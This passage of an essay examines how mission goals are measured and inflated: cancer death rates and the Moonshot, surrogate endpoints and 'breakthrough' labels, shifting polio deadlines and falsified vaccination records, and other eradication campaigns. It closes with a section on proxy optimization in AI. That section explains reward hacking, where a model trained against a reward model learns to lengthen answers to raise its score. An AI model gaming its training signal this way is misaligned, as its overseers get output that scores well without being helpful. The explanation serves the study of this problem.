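The biostatistician John Bailar and his colleague Elaine Smith made mortality central to the debate in *Progress against Cancer?*, a 1986 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They found that between 1950 and 1982 reported survival had improved but the age-adjusted death rate had risen. They considered the death rate the best single measure, concluded that "we are losing the war against cancer", and called for research to shift from treatment to prevention.

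Defenders of the cancer programme objected that a single rate hid progress against particular diseases. The objection was fair, because smoking had caused a rapid rise in lung cancer that could outweigh gains against other cancers. Bailar and Smith acknowledged progress against several uncommon cancers, but it did not change their main conclusion, because the institute's goal for 2000 concerned all cancers together.

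Bailar returned to the question with Heather Gornik in *Cancer Undefeated* (1997). The cancer death rate in 1994 was 6 percent higher than in 1970, although it had fallen by 1 percent since 1991. They attributed the recent changes mainly to fewer people getting certain cancers and to earlier detection, and found the effect of new treatments largely disappointing. Barnett Kramer and Richard Klausner, of the National Cancer Institute, replied in the same journal with *Grappling with Cancer: Defeatism versus the Reality of Progress*.

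Later figures support part of each side's case. The small decline that Bailar and Gornik noticed was the start of a long one, and by 2023 the cancer death rate had fallen 34 percent from its peak, to 141.4 per 100,000. But much of the decline came from prevention, as they had argued. The share of American adults who smoke fell from 42 percent in 1964 to 11 percent in 2023, and men's death rate from lung cancer has dropped by 62 percent since 1990.

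Treatment has contributed more recently. Siegel and colleagues cite an estimate that better survival among patients at the same stage of disease prevented nearly 174,000 deaths between 2010 and 2019. They estimate that the whole decline in the death rate since 1991, whatever its causes, has averted 4.8 million deaths. This figure rests on the untestable assumption that the death rate would otherwise have stayed at its peak.

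Some measures make progress look worse than it is. Cancer killed 613,352 Americans in 2023, 4,981 more than the year before, because the population had grown and aged. The death rate fell by 1.5 percent. *Treating Cancer as a Public Health Problem*, in Issues in Science and Technology, makes the same point about 1999, when a record number of Americans died of cancer eight years after the rate had peaked.

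### The Moonshot

The Cancer Moonshot began in 2016 as a research initiative led by Biden, then vice-president. When he relaunched it as president in 2022, he spoke of ending "cancer as we know it", a goal too vague to score, but he also set a goal of cutting the cancer death rate by at least half in 25 years.

To halve by 2047, the rate has to fall by about 2.7 percent a year. If it keeps falling by 1.5 percent a year, as it has since 2001, it will be only 31 percent lower by then. At that pace, the country would not reach the American Cancer Society's target for 2015 until the early 2040s.

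The latest national figures, for 2023, cover only the first year after the relaunch, so it is too early to say the goal has been missed. The Moonshot funding that Congress approved in 2016 ran out in 2023, and Siegel and colleagues warn that proposed federal cuts to cancer research and health insurance threaten further progress. There is precedent for the required pace, however. The death rate from lung cancer, which kills more Americans than any other cancer, has fallen by 4.1 percent a year since 2013.

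## Presenting small advances as breakthroughs

A new cancer drug can take years to affect the national death rate. Until then, much of the news about progress comes from trials of individual drugs. The people reporting these trials can make a result sound larger without saying anything false or changing any criterion for success, such as a national goal of halving cancer deaths. Suppose patients with an advanced cancer live for a median of 8 months, and those who take a new drug live for 10.5. The company may announce that the drug shrank tumours in half the patients, which doesn't necessarily mean they lived longer. It may say that the drug cut the risk of death by 24 percent, which sounds like more than two and a half months, or it may call the drug a breakthrough.

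### Surrogate endpoints

An endpoint is an outcome that a trial measures. The most direct one for a deadly cancer is overall survival, the time from the start of treatment until death from any cause. A surrogate endpoint is a proxy for how long or how well patients live, and usually gives an answer sooner. Elbaz, Haslam and Prasad (2024), in *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals*, define the two most common:

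- Response rate is the share of patients whose tumours shrink by at least 30 percent.
- Progression-free survival is the time until the cancer gets worse or the patient dies.

A drug can improve both without lengthening anyone's life. For example, it may stop a tumour growing for three months, after which the tumour grows faster than before. Survival figures can also understate a drug's effect, because patients in the comparison group may go on to receive an equally good treatment.

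Since 1992 the FDA has granted "accelerated approval" to drugs for serious diseases if they improve a surrogate measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. The agency also grants regular approval based on surrogates, usually without requiring a further trial.

Researchers check a surrogate, such as progression-free survival, by comparing many trials. If it is a good guide to survival, the drugs that delay progression most should also extend life most. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care considers a surrogate highly reliable only if the correlation between the two effects is at least 0.85 at the low end of its margin of error, according to *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* (2026). Surrogates in cancer trials generally fall short of this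 standard. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) describes their association with survival or quality of life as weak to moderate.

The correlation is an imperfect test, however. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* (2026), a simulation study of cancer screening, found that a valid surrogate can have a correlation far from 1, and that an invalid one can have a significant correlation. What happened to the drugs themselves is therefore also relevant.

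### What later trials found

Elbaz and colleagues traced 392 FDA approvals of cancer drugs between 2006 and January 2023, counting each use of a drug separately.

| Evidence on overall survival | Approvals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Longer survival was the basis for approval | 87 | 22% |
| Approved on a surrogate, later shown to extend survival | 38 | 10% |
| Approved on a surrogate, later tested, no gain shown | 109 | 28% |
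| Approved on a surrogate, survival never tested | 130 | 33% |
| Withdrawn from the market | 28 | 7% |

Only 32 percent of the approvals therefore had evidence of longer survival. Many of the rest were for drugs that nobody had tested for it, mostly because their trials had no comparison group. Among the surrogate-based approvals that researchers did test, about one in four showed a survival gain. Some of the others may have extended survival in trials too small to detect it. But Elbaz and colleagues also used a generous standard, counting a drug as a success if any trial was positive, even if others were not.

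Confirmation of an accelerated approval can be weaker than it sounds. Edward Cliff and colleagues at Harvard Medical School studied 46 accelerated approvals that had had at least five years for a confirmatory trial. *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), a report from the American Association for Cancer Research, shows that 43 percent demonstrated a clinical benefit, yet the FDA converted 63 percent to regular approval. One reason is that, although the requirement to verify a clinical benefit had not changed, a confirmatory trial could meet it with another surrogate. In the 48 conversions the researchers found across a longer period, the evidence was overall survival in 40 percent and progression-free survival, a surrogate, in 44 percent.

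The FDA's draft guidance *Approaches to Assessment of Overall Survival in Oncology Clinical Trials* (2025) recommends that companies plan to analyse survival in randomized cancer trials. When survival is not the main endpoint, the analysis is meant to check for harm, according to Pink Sheet's *Oncology*. Checking for harm is an easier test than showing that patients live longer.

### Percentages and months

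*Efficacy and Safety Evidence Supporting Cancer Drug Approvals in Switzerland (2001–2020)*, a 2026 analysis of 241 randomized trials, found that the approved cancer drugs reduced the risk of death by 24 percent and the risk of progression or recurrence by 45 percent. In the subset of trials that reported medians for both groups, the typical drug extended survival by 2.42 months and delayed progression or recurrence by 3.47 months.

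A 24 percent lower risk of death does not mean that the drug saves a quarter of the patients who would have died. It compares how fast patients are dying in the two groups. If each group's risk stays constant over time, then

new median survival = old median survival ÷ (1 − reduction in risk)

For the imaginary drug, this gives 8 ÷ 0.76, or about 10.5 months, a gain of 2.5 months. After two years, 79 of every 100 patients on the drug would have died, compared with 88 of every 100 others. For a slower cancer with a median survival of 60 months, the same 24 percent reduction would add 19 months, so a reader can't work out the gain in survival from the percentage alone.

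American figures are similar. *Advances in cancer therapy* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Michaeli, 2023) found a median survival gain of 2.80 months in the trials behind FDA approvals from 2003 to 2021. The drugs extended survival by more than six months in only 16 of the 374 approved uses.

Even the largest gains need checking, because some are due in large part to luck. Michaeli and colleagues list olaratumab as one of the few drugs driving progress. It appeared to extend the lives of patients with soft tissue sarcoma by 11.8 months, but it had left the market after failing in a larger trial, according to *Prices and Trends in FDA-Approved Medications for Sarcomas*. Michaeli and colleagues also warn that the small trials behind many first approvals can overstate a drug's benefit.

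### Stronger words

In June 2015 Matthew Abola, a medical student, and Vinay Prasad, a cancer specialist, searched Google News for articles that applied any of ten words, such as "miracle", "cure" and "game changer", to cancer drugs. Their paper, *The Use of Superlatives in Cancer Research* (2016), reported 94 articles over five days that applied these words to 36 drugs, 97 times in all, according to The Incidental Economist's *I couldn’t love this study more*. Half of the drugs had no FDA approval for any use, and 14 percent had no results from trials in people. Journalists supplied 55 percent of the superlatives and doctors 27 percent.

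The odds are against drugs at such an early stage. Even among cancer therapies that had reached the first phase of human trials between 2006 and 2015, only 5 percent could expect eventual approval, according to an industry analysis cited in *Are cancer patients better off if they participate in clinical trials?*

Abola and Prasad's study was small, and they searched only for articles containing superlatives, so the results do not show how common such articles are. They also searched three weeks after the field's main annual conference, as the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Be cautious about superlatives in cancer drug reporting* points out. Prasad accepts that some drugs deserve the praise. One is Gleevec, which gave nearly all patients with the chronic phase of one type of leukaemia a normal life expectancy. But he told The Lund Report that calling every marginal gain a home run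 "doesn't force us to aim higher". Treating two extra months as a triumph would be a case of eroding goals.

Researchers also use stronger language in their own writing. *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts* (Millar, Batalo and Budgell, 2022) examined 901,717 abstracts of successful grant applications to the National Institutes of Health from 1985 to 2020, and found that 130 promotional adjectives had become more frequent. *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications* (2023), by the same researchers, examined 2.4 million journal abstracts of research the agency had funded, and found that 133 of 139 such adjectives had become more common.

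The two trends rose together, and Millar and colleagues conclude that promotional language in papers comes partly from habits researchers form when writing grant applications. That is plausible, but two trends that rise over 35 years will correlate even if neither causes the other, and scientific English may simply have become more emphatic.

Spin, which here means describing a trial favourably although its main result was not statistically significant, is harder to excuse. The common phrase "a trend towards significance" suggests that a few more patients would have made the result significant, when they might equally have moved it the other way. Researchers who reviewed a year of articles in four leading cancer journals, from November 2016 to October 2017, found that authors often described non-significant results as trends, according to Penn DBEI, a biostatistics department at the University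 of Pennsylvania. Many of these results were not close to significant. Trial registration can fix the main outcome in advance, but it does not control how authors describe the result.

### The "breakthrough therapy" label

Congress created the breakthrough therapy designation in 2012 to speed up the development of promising drugs. According to FDA's *Breakthrough Therapy*, a drug qualifies if it treats a serious condition and preliminary clinical evidence indicates that it may be substantially better than available treatments. The evidence can be an effect on a surrogate endpoint, or on a biological marker that does not yet qualify as one. The company receives intensive advice from FDA and attention from the agency's senior managers. FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the drug must still meet the usual standards for approval.

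The FDA's "breakthrough therapy" label describes a drug's promise partway through development, and later evidence may never show whether the drug fulfils it. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) examined 157 approvals of drugs with the label. All 52 accelerated approvals relied on surrogate end points, which stand in for direct measures of benefit to patients, as did 61 of the 105 regular approvals. The FDA required a later study to confirm efficacy for all of the accelerated approvals, but for only four of the 61 regular approvals that relied on surrogates.

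The evidence that labelled drugs work better than others is mixed. *Special FDA designations for drug development* (2023) describes one study of 58 drugs that found no significant difference in response rates or progression-free survival, and another in which labelled drugs did better on two of four scales of clinical benefit.

"Breakthrough" is a much stronger word in everyday English than in the FDA's usage. *A Randomized Trial Testing US Food and Drug Administration "Breakthrough" Language* (2015) tested the word's effect on 597 American adults, who read about a lung cancer drug in wording based on an FDA press release. Adding "breakthrough" to a description that gave only the facts raised the share who rated the drug very or completely effective from 11 to 25 percent, according to AJMC's *Dissecting the Patient Perception of FDA's Breakthrough Designation*. The share who considered the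 evidence strong rose from 43 to 63 percent. Explaining the term reduced the number who wrongly believed that the drug had been proven to save lives.

The participants were online volunteers with a mean age of 36, so patients facing a real decision might react differently. The FDA told Live Science (*Doctors to FDA*) that its press releases are factual and match the descriptions required by law. Two editors of the journal that published the experiment nevertheless urged Congress and the FDA to stop using the word.

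Doctors also misread the label. *What do doctors know about FDA drug approval standards* (Deak, 2016) reports a survey of 692 American physicians by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues, in which more than three quarters wrongly thought that the label meant high-quality evidence of greater effectiveness. When asked to choose between a drug with the label and one with promising early results but no proven effect on survival or symptoms, 94 percent chose the drug with the label. That preference may be partly reasonable, since the label also means that regulators saw signs of an advantage over existing treatments. The wrong answers about the quality of the evidence are therefore stronger evidence that doctors misread the label.

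Patients may not learn about the uncertainty from their doctors. In a survey reported in *Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices* (2024), fewer than half of the physicians said they told patients when a drug's approval rested on a surrogate endpoint. In interviews reported in *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty* (2026), few patients knew that drugs could be approved by different routes, and some assumed that an approved drug was better than the standard treatment.

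### The case for surrogates and small gains

Waiting for survival data also leads to deaths if the drug works. Naci and colleagues estimated how much longer older Americans lived because they received cancer drugs under accelerated approval instead of waiting for confirmatory trials. About 179,000 people insured by Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, received drugs for 90 uses given accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. Together they gained an estimated 76,164 years of life, an average of about five months per person.

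Three approvals, all for lung cancer or melanoma, accounted for 68 percent of the gains, and more than half of the patients received drugs for uses with no demonstrated survival benefit. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained. These totals are approximate because they come from a model that extends trial results to Medicare patients. Still, requiring survival data before any approval would have delayed the three successful approvals too.

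The delay might be shorter than defenders of surrogates suppose. The 2026 prostate cancer paper that gives the German thresholds also cites an analysis in which surrogates saved relatively little time. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (2025) found that the cancer drugs with the greatest benefit tended to complete their confirmatory trials soonest, which suggests that a long wait for results is a sign that a drug may have less benefit.

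Michaeli and colleagues argue that small gains add up, because patients now receive several treatments in combination or one after another. This is right when each new drug improves on the treatment before it. Five successive gains of 2.8 months would give a patient 14 more months. But the approvals cover many different cancers, so most of the gains go to different people. A few patients may also do extremely well without changing the median, and trials at the time of approval are often too short to identify them.

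None of these arguments requires calling a drug a breakthrough. The FDA could approve it just as early and state plainly that nobody knows whether it extends life. In a May 2025 survey experiment with 1,105 American adults, Cherla, a researcher at the London School of Economics, found that four of five statements about uncertainty made people less likely to take a new cancer drug. Some of those people would turn down a drug that could help them, but they would be better informed.

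### Deadlines or competition

The evidence links inflated claims mainly to competition for money and attention. In CancerNetwork's *Vinay Prasad on the Use of Exaggerated Language in Cancer Research*, Prasad says that small companies want larger ones to buy them, researchers want their trials to matter, and journalists want readers. Press releases do seem to attract coverage. Of the 20 journal articles with the most news mentions in *What cancer research makes the news?*, 15 had one. Some commentators also blamed the National Institutes of Health for the language in the grant applications it receives, so Millar and colleagues studied the agency's own calls for proposals in a follow-up paper, *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)* (2022).

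None of these studies compared researchers who faced a public deadline with researchers who did not. A deadline could plausibly increase exaggeration, since a director who has promised results by a certain year needs good news before then. The grant abstracts could be used to test this. If deadlines have this effect, promotional language should have risen faster in cancer grants than in other medical grants between 2003 and 2006, while von Eschenbach was promising to end death from cancer by 2015.

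## Moving the date and keeping the target: polio and other eradication campaigns

The campaign to eradicate polio has missed six deadlines since 2000, but its target has stayed at zero. Polio is a viral infection that mostly affects young children. It spreads through faeces and contaminated water and can cause permanent paralysis within hours. In 1988 there were about 350,000 cases, and the virus was circulating in more than 125 countries. That year the World Health Assembly resolved to eradicate polio by 2000 (*Global polio eradication effort struggles with the end game*, Daily Excelsior). WHO, Rotary International, UNICEF and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention formed the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI) to do it.

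### The dates

| Deadline | What the programme promised | Wild polio cases that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Eradication | About 700 |
| 2005 | Certification that wild polio had gone | About 2,000 |
| 2012 | An end to transmission | 223 |
| 2014 | An end to wild transmission | 359 |
| 2016 | An end to wild transmission | 37 |
| 2023 | An end to transmission of wild virus and of type 2 vaccine-derived virus | 12 |
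| 2027 | Certification that wild polio has gone | – |
| 2029 | Certification that type 2 vaccine-derived virus has gone | – |

GPEI's oversight board chose the last two dates in July 2024. When GPEI (2024) announced them that October, it also raised the budget for the period from $4.8 billion to $6.9 billion. Donors had promised $4.5 billion of that. By then the campaign had cost more than $20 billion.

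GPEI revised the dates openly. It announced the new ones, published the extra cost and issued a plan explaining what had gone wrong, including poor vaccination campaigns, war, and outbreaks larger than it had expected. But the announcement did not mention the target of 2000 or the two goals missed in 2023. The plan, *Polio eradication strategy 2022-2026*, calls the dates set for 2022–2026 "the original timeline". Comparing each new date only with the previous one makes a delay of 27 years look like a delay of one to three years.

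Wild polio came closest to disappearing in 2021, when Afghanistan and Pakistan, the only countries where it has never stopped spreading, together reported five cases. They had 22 in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 99 in 2024. EMPHNET's *Vaccines are bringing us closer to the eradication of polio* quotes WHO's director-general as giving a figure of 41 for 2025. This was probably incomplete, because Pakistan had already reported 26 cases by that autumn, according to coverage of a programme review in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, and Afghanistan's total for the year is now 21.

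Afghanistan's polio case count had doubled to 42 by 23 October 2026 (Xinhua, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*, 2026). Afghan officials blamed the mass return of refugees from Pakistan. Pakistan had 11 cases by the end of November (Xinhua, *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026*, 2026). By early December the two countries together had at least 60 (Rahmati, *Afghanistan and Pakistan Record 60 Polio Cases in 2026*, 2026).

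### How certification works

GPEI cannot declare polio eradicated on its own authority. The decision passes through three levels:

1. In each country, a committee of experts from outside the vaccination programme assembles the evidence that the virus has stopped spreading.
2. A commission for each WHO region examines the national files. It certifies the region only when every country in it qualifies.
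3. The Global Commission for the Certification of the Eradication of Poliomyelitis reviews the regions and decides for the world.

Five of the six regions have passed. The sixth, the Eastern Mediterranean, includes Afghanistan and Pakistan.

The commissions usually require a region to find no wild virus for at least three years while its surveillance meets a set standard. One year without cases is not enough, because only about one wild infection in 200 causes paralysis. If the virus infects 200 children, the chance that none of them is paralysed is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. After 1,000 infections, it is below 1 percent. A short chain of infections can therefore go unnoticed, but a long one will almost certainly be detected if somebody examines the children who become paralysed.

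To meet that standard, doctors report every child under 15 who develops sudden limp paralysis, whatever the cause. Illnesses other than polio cause it at a fairly steady rate, so a country that is looking properly should find at least one case a year per 100,000 children even if it has no polio. Health workers must also collect two stool samples within 14 days of the start of paralysis in at least 80 percent of cases and send them to an accredited laboratory. Many countries also test sewage, which can reveal the virus before it paralyses anyone.

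This design removes the easiest way to make the figures look better, which is to search less. A leprosy programme could lower its count that way, but a polio programme that searches less finds too few paralysed children and fails the surveillance test.

The commission is also committed to deciding on the evidence regardless of outside pressure or deadlines, according to the Independent Monitoring Board's *The Glass Mountain* (2025). GPEI therefore cannot meet its 2027 deadline, although the date has not yet passed. Three years without wild virus would have had to begin by the end of 2024, and even a two-year wait by the end of 2025, but there were cases in 2026.

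### Smallpox

Smallpox is the only human disease ever eradicated. The World Health Assembly voted for eradication in 1959, but the effort made little headway, and in 1967 a stronger campaign began, meant to finish in ten years. The last person to catch the disease naturally, a hospital cook in Somalia named Ali Maow Maalin, fell ill in October 1977. That was about ten months after the target date, but people now rarely think of the campaign as late.

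International commissions then visited countries where the disease had recently spread or where records were poor. They required two years of effective searching after the last known case. Investigators looked for fresh pockmarks on children's faces and followed up rumours. WHO offered $1,000 to anyone who reported a genuine case. A global commission signed the certificate in December 1979, and the Assembly accepted it in May 1980.

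Smallpox eradication was much easier to certify than polio eradication. Nearly everyone who caught smallpox developed an unmistakable rash, so investigators could trace each case to its source. The vaccine also could not start a smallpox outbreak, because it contained a different virus.

### Types 2 and 3: partial success or relabelling?

Wild polio comes in three types, and immunity to one gives little protection against the others. The last known case of wild type 2 occurred in India in 1999, and the global commission certified that type as eradicated in 2015. Wild type 3 last appeared in Nigeria in 2012, and the commission certified its eradication in October 2019, leaving only type 1.

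Certifying the types separately kept the target, because each type is a separate virus that has to be stopped separately, and the test for each was still zero. The commission waited 16 years after one type was last detected and seven after the other. A sceptic could still call this relabelling, since the Assembly had promised to rid the world of polio, not of two types out of three, and the 2019 announcement gave the programme good news in a year when wild type 1 cases rose from 33 to 176. But GPEI went on reporting type 1 as unfinished, so the completed stages did not replace the goal of ending all polio.

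Type 2 is more difficult. The oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened virus, which vaccinated children pass on to others. Where few children are immune, the virus can keep spreading and regain the ability to cause paralysis. Once wild type 2 had gone, the vaccine was the only remaining source of type 2 polio, so in April 2016 countries switched to an oral vaccine without type 2.

Children born after the switch had little protection against catching and spreading type 2, and strains descended from the old vaccine were still circulating. Health workers fought the resulting outbreaks with more type 2 oral vaccine, which started new ones. Outbreaks occurred in more than 40 countries and paralysed more than 3,000 children, according to an expert report commissioned by WHO and cited in *The world nearly beat polio*, an Associated Press investigation (Cheng and Butt, 2025). The claim that type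 2 had been eradicated was therefore true only of the wild virus.

### A stricter test

GPEI's 2022–2026 strategy set two goals for the end of 2023, to stop wild poliovirus type 1 and to stop vaccine-derived type 2, although it could have left vaccine-derived cases out of its criterion. The Independent Monitoring Board's *Twenty Second Report* (2023) argued that the two goals deserved equal standing because both viruses can do children the same harm. Nigeria, for example, became the centre of a surge of almost a thousand vaccine-derived cases soon after officials certified it free of wild polio.

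The change made success harder to declare, unlike a quiet redefinition that lowers the target. A newer form of the type 2 oral vaccine, which is less likely to regain the ability to cause paralysis, has helped. GPEI counted 688 vaccine-derived type 2 cases in 2022 and 196 in 2024 up to early November. GPEI stopped 100 of the 152 type 2 outbreaks since 2016 within the recommended 120 days.

The 2024 plan still leaves room for confusion. It sets an earlier date for the wild virus, so GPEI could celebrate eradication while vaccine-derived virus was still paralysing children. The 2029 goal covers only type 2 vaccine-derived virus, so even after meeting both goals, GPEI would still have to stop vaccine-derived types 1 and 3 to bring polio to zero. The plan mostly calls these viruses "variant poliovirus", with "vaccine-derived" as an alternative. The newer name may avoid alarming parents, but it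 hides where the virus came from.

### "Almost there"

People can still exaggerate how close they are to a fixed target. The Independent Monitoring Board, a panel of outside experts chaired by England's former chief medical officer Liam Donaldson, began reviewing GPEI in 2010 and does not show it drafts of its reports. *Ten months and counting* (2012) was named after the time left until that year's deadline. After that deadline and a later one had passed, the Board still found much to admire in the commitment of the remaining countries in its 2017 report, according to The Express Tribune.

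By 2023 it was less patient. Looking back to its early years, it described the programme's public "almost there" narrative as "close to magical thinking". The programme had also been reluctant to change its methods. GPEI had relied on technical skill and separate polio campaigns, and had been slow to deal with communities' distrust, politics, and the shortage of women on vaccination teams.

In 2018, for example, the programme said it was on the brink of stopping wild polio. At about the same time, experts the Board had sent to the affected countries reported many serious concerns. Large outbreaks followed in Pakistan and Afghanistan. In July 2023 GPEI's leaders again told the Board that the end was near, noting that the virus had been absent from its old strongholds for a year or more. The Board judged that the programme would very probably miss its wild polio goal, and the virus returned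 to all of those strongholds within about a year.

Dawn reports that the Board later concluded that Pakistan's progress from 2021 to 2023 was probably a by-product of measures against Covid-19. If so, the record low of 2021 was a poor measure of how well the vaccination campaigns were working, and the programme had taken a temporary drop in cases as evidence that its methods would eradicate polio.

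The optimism has continued. In August 2025, WHO's polio director said he believed authorities would end the spread of polio in the next 12 to 18 months. In July 2026, when Pakistan had reported three cases that year, WHO spoke of a "historic opportunity" (Ahmed, 2026, *WHO sees 'historic opportunity' to end polio in Pakistan*). By the end of November, Pakistan had reported eight more. Eleven cases is still a large improvement on 2024, but small counts are a poor basis for forecasts because one missed district can multiply them. WHO also has a financial reason to sound hopeful, since its officials have privately admitted that it would be hard to keep donors' money coming without success.

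### Falsified vaccination records

Managers cannot run a campaign on case counts alone, so they also track how many children have received the vaccine. Workers mark a child's little finger with ink after giving the drops. The mark is a proxy for the dose, which is itself a proxy for immunity.

Sughra Ayaz, who has vaccinated children door to door in Pakistan for ten years, told the Associated Press that some managers had ordered workers to mark children as vaccinated when they were not. "There is so much pressure," she said. Cheng and Butt also obtained internal WHO reviews of campaigns in both countries over the past decade. The reviews describe falsified records, untrained relatives standing in for health workers, and teams that reported using more vials of vaccine than they had received. In Nawzad, Afghanistan, a team covered half its area in 2017 and missed 250 households. Village elders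 said nobody had come for at least two years.

The evidence shows that falsification occurred in several places and that senior managers knew of it from at least 2017, but it does not show how many recorded vaccinations were false. WHO's polio director acknowledged "operational challenges" and replied that the programme monitors its work robustly. But GPEI's 2024 plan includes measures against "fake finger-marking", so the programme does not deny that it happens.

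This is goal displacement, and it happened even though nobody had changed the criterion for success. Local managers had to deliver high coverage figures, and marking a child's finger was easier than persuading a reluctant family to accept the vaccine. The strict criterion did limit the damage, because the virus still shows up in sewage when children are marked but not vaccinated. In 2024 laboratories found wild virus in 741 environmental samples from the two countries. If the programme had judged success by the number of children recorded as vaccinated, it might have declared success years ago.

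GPEI's remedies include real-time data from mobile phones, independent audits and incentives for teams that perform well. Audits should help by raising the chance of catching a false record. The incentives could make things worse if supervisors judge performance by figures that the teams themselves report.

Displacement can also mean neglecting everything else, and in the polio campaign this has made the target harder to reach. Svea Closser, a professor of international health at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that people in both countries were less resistant to vaccination decades ago, and are now angry that officials care so much about polio and so little about measles or tuberculosis. Villagers have staged hundreds of boycotts since 2023, asking for medicine, food and electricity.

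### Guinea worm and malaria

The campaign against Guinea worm, a parasite that people catch from drinking water, has also kept its target and moved its date. The worm emerges through the skin about a year after infection. There is no vaccine or drug, so health workers teach people to filter their water and to keep out of ponds while a worm is emerging. Cases fell from an estimated 3.5 million in 1986 to 15 in 2024. The first target date was 1995, later ones included 2009, 2015 and 2020, and the current one is 2030.

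Part of the delay came from infections in dogs, which health workers in Chad began to find in 2012. In some later years they found well over a thousand infected dogs, which could put larvae back into the ponds people drank from. WHO now expects countries to stop infections in animals as well as people before it certifies them. As with vaccine-derived polio, officials tightened the criterion after learning that the old one would not secure the programme's aim. If they had counted only people, they could have come very close to declaring success while the parasite was still common in dogs.

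The malaria campaign changed its target instead. WHO launched a global eradication programme in 1955, relying mainly on spraying houses with the insecticide DDT. Many countries, especially in Europe and the Americas, got rid of the disease, but mosquitoes became resistant, money ran short, and the programme made little attempt in most of tropical Africa. In 1969 the World Health Assembly openly changed the strategy, keeping eradication as a distant ideal but telling countries where eradication was not feasible that they should control the disease instead.

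This was more honest than redefining "eradication" to fit what had been achieved, but funding and interest declined. India, which had reported fewer than 100,000 cases a year in the early 1960s, reported more than six million in 1976. The 1969 decision was only one cause, since the resurgence had begun earlier and resistance was spreading anyway. Even so, the example explains why polio's leaders are afraid to admit defeat.

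### Whether to extend again

Critics of another extension think GPEI is expecting a different result from the same methods. Roland Sutter, who formerly led polio research at WHO, said that more than $1 billion in outside money had produced no progress in Pakistan in five years. Scott Barrett, a professor at Columbia University, wants a public inquiry, particularly into the 2016 switch. The programme spends about $1 billion a year, which could pay for other health care in the same villages.

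GPEI replies that stopping would be worse. It warns that without a dedicated effort, polio would paralyse many thousands of children a year within a decade, and it estimates that eradication would save $33.1 billion by 2100 compared with controlling the virus indefinitely. On that estimate, the $2.1 billion added to the budget in 2024 is worth spending if it raises the chance of eventual success by more than about 6 percentage points. The true threshold is higher because most of the savings lie decades away, though the calculation also leaves out the value of sparing children from paralysis, which would lower it.

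This argument could justify extensions for ever, which is its weakness. The prize stays large and each extension costs little beside it, so another one will always seem worth funding. A better test is whether the chance of success is rising, and the answer depends on the period. Wild cases fell by 98 percent between 2005 and 2016, and India, where many had thought eradication nearly impossible, reported its last case in 2011. Ending the campaign after the second missed deadline would have been a bad mistake. Since 2016, however, the annual count has gone from 37 to five to 99 and back to about 60, with no clear trend, so the record supports the early extensions much better than the latest.

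In its 2025 report, the Board describes a possible middle course, managing a virus that continues to circulate while protecting the population, and says this might prove more realistic than eradication. The certification commission would need to write separate criteria for it. That would reserve the word "eradication" for zero, as the malaria decision did, whereas the leprosy campaign used "elimination" for a level above zero.

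Donors may settle the question first. In 2025 the United States withdrew from WHO and closed its aid agency, which had spent $1.8 billion on polio over nearly three decades. Britain has since decided to end its direct funding of GPEI (Levin, 2026, *World Polio Day*). The programme's laboratories and local health workers also help people with other diseases. *The Fight To Save What Polio Eradication Built* (Adepoju, 2026) reports that countries must now decide which parts of that system to keep.

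## Proxy optimization in AI systems and how far the parallel holds

The polio managers who told workers to mark unvaccinated children's fingers were improving the score on a proxy and neglecting the aim it stood for. AI developers face a similar problem because they train models by rewarding a proxy for what they want. The problem is easier to study in AI, since researchers can repeat a training run many times and change one thing at a time.

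### Training against a proxy

Suppose a company wants a language model to give helpful answers. People are too slow and expensive to judge every answer in training, so the company shows them a limited number of pairs of answers and records which answer they prefer in each pair. It then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these preferences and score any answer. In reinforcement learning, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a training program adjusts the language model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

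The aim is helpfulness and the proxy is the reward model's score. If the longer answers in the sample were usually better, the reward model may give points for length. Further training will then keep lengthening answers after the extra length has stopped helping. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, mention seeing this in some of their experiments. It is an example of reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its training or test signal in a way its designers did not want. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever raises the score.

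A proxy can rise while the aim falls even if the proxy measures something good. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, imagines that we value happiness (x) and beauty (y) equally but can measure only happiness. Resources are limited, so that 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20, and each extra unit of either costs twice as much as the one before. Starting from 3 of each, one route to the greatest possible happiness is:

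| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | Total (the aim) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first there are resources to spare, so pursuing happiness also raises the total. Once the spare resources run out, every gain in happiness reduces beauty.

But proxy optimization does not always end badly. With 2 of each at the start, the total would still end at 4.25, slightly better than the original 4. Neth uses this case to criticize a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), who proved that maximizing a proxy eventually drives everything it leaves out to the lowest possible level. The harm depends on how low that level is. Polio's surveillance standard sets a minimum of this kind for the search for cases.

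### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimization can make a proxy diverge from its aim. Missions provide an example of each.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High scores are partly luck, so choosing the highest also selects the luckiest | The cancer drug olaratumab appeared to add 11.8 months of life, then failed in a larger trial |
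| Extremal | The proxy tracks the aim over the usual range but not at extreme values | Reading more short pieces of DNA filled gaps in the human genome until mostly repetitive regions remained |
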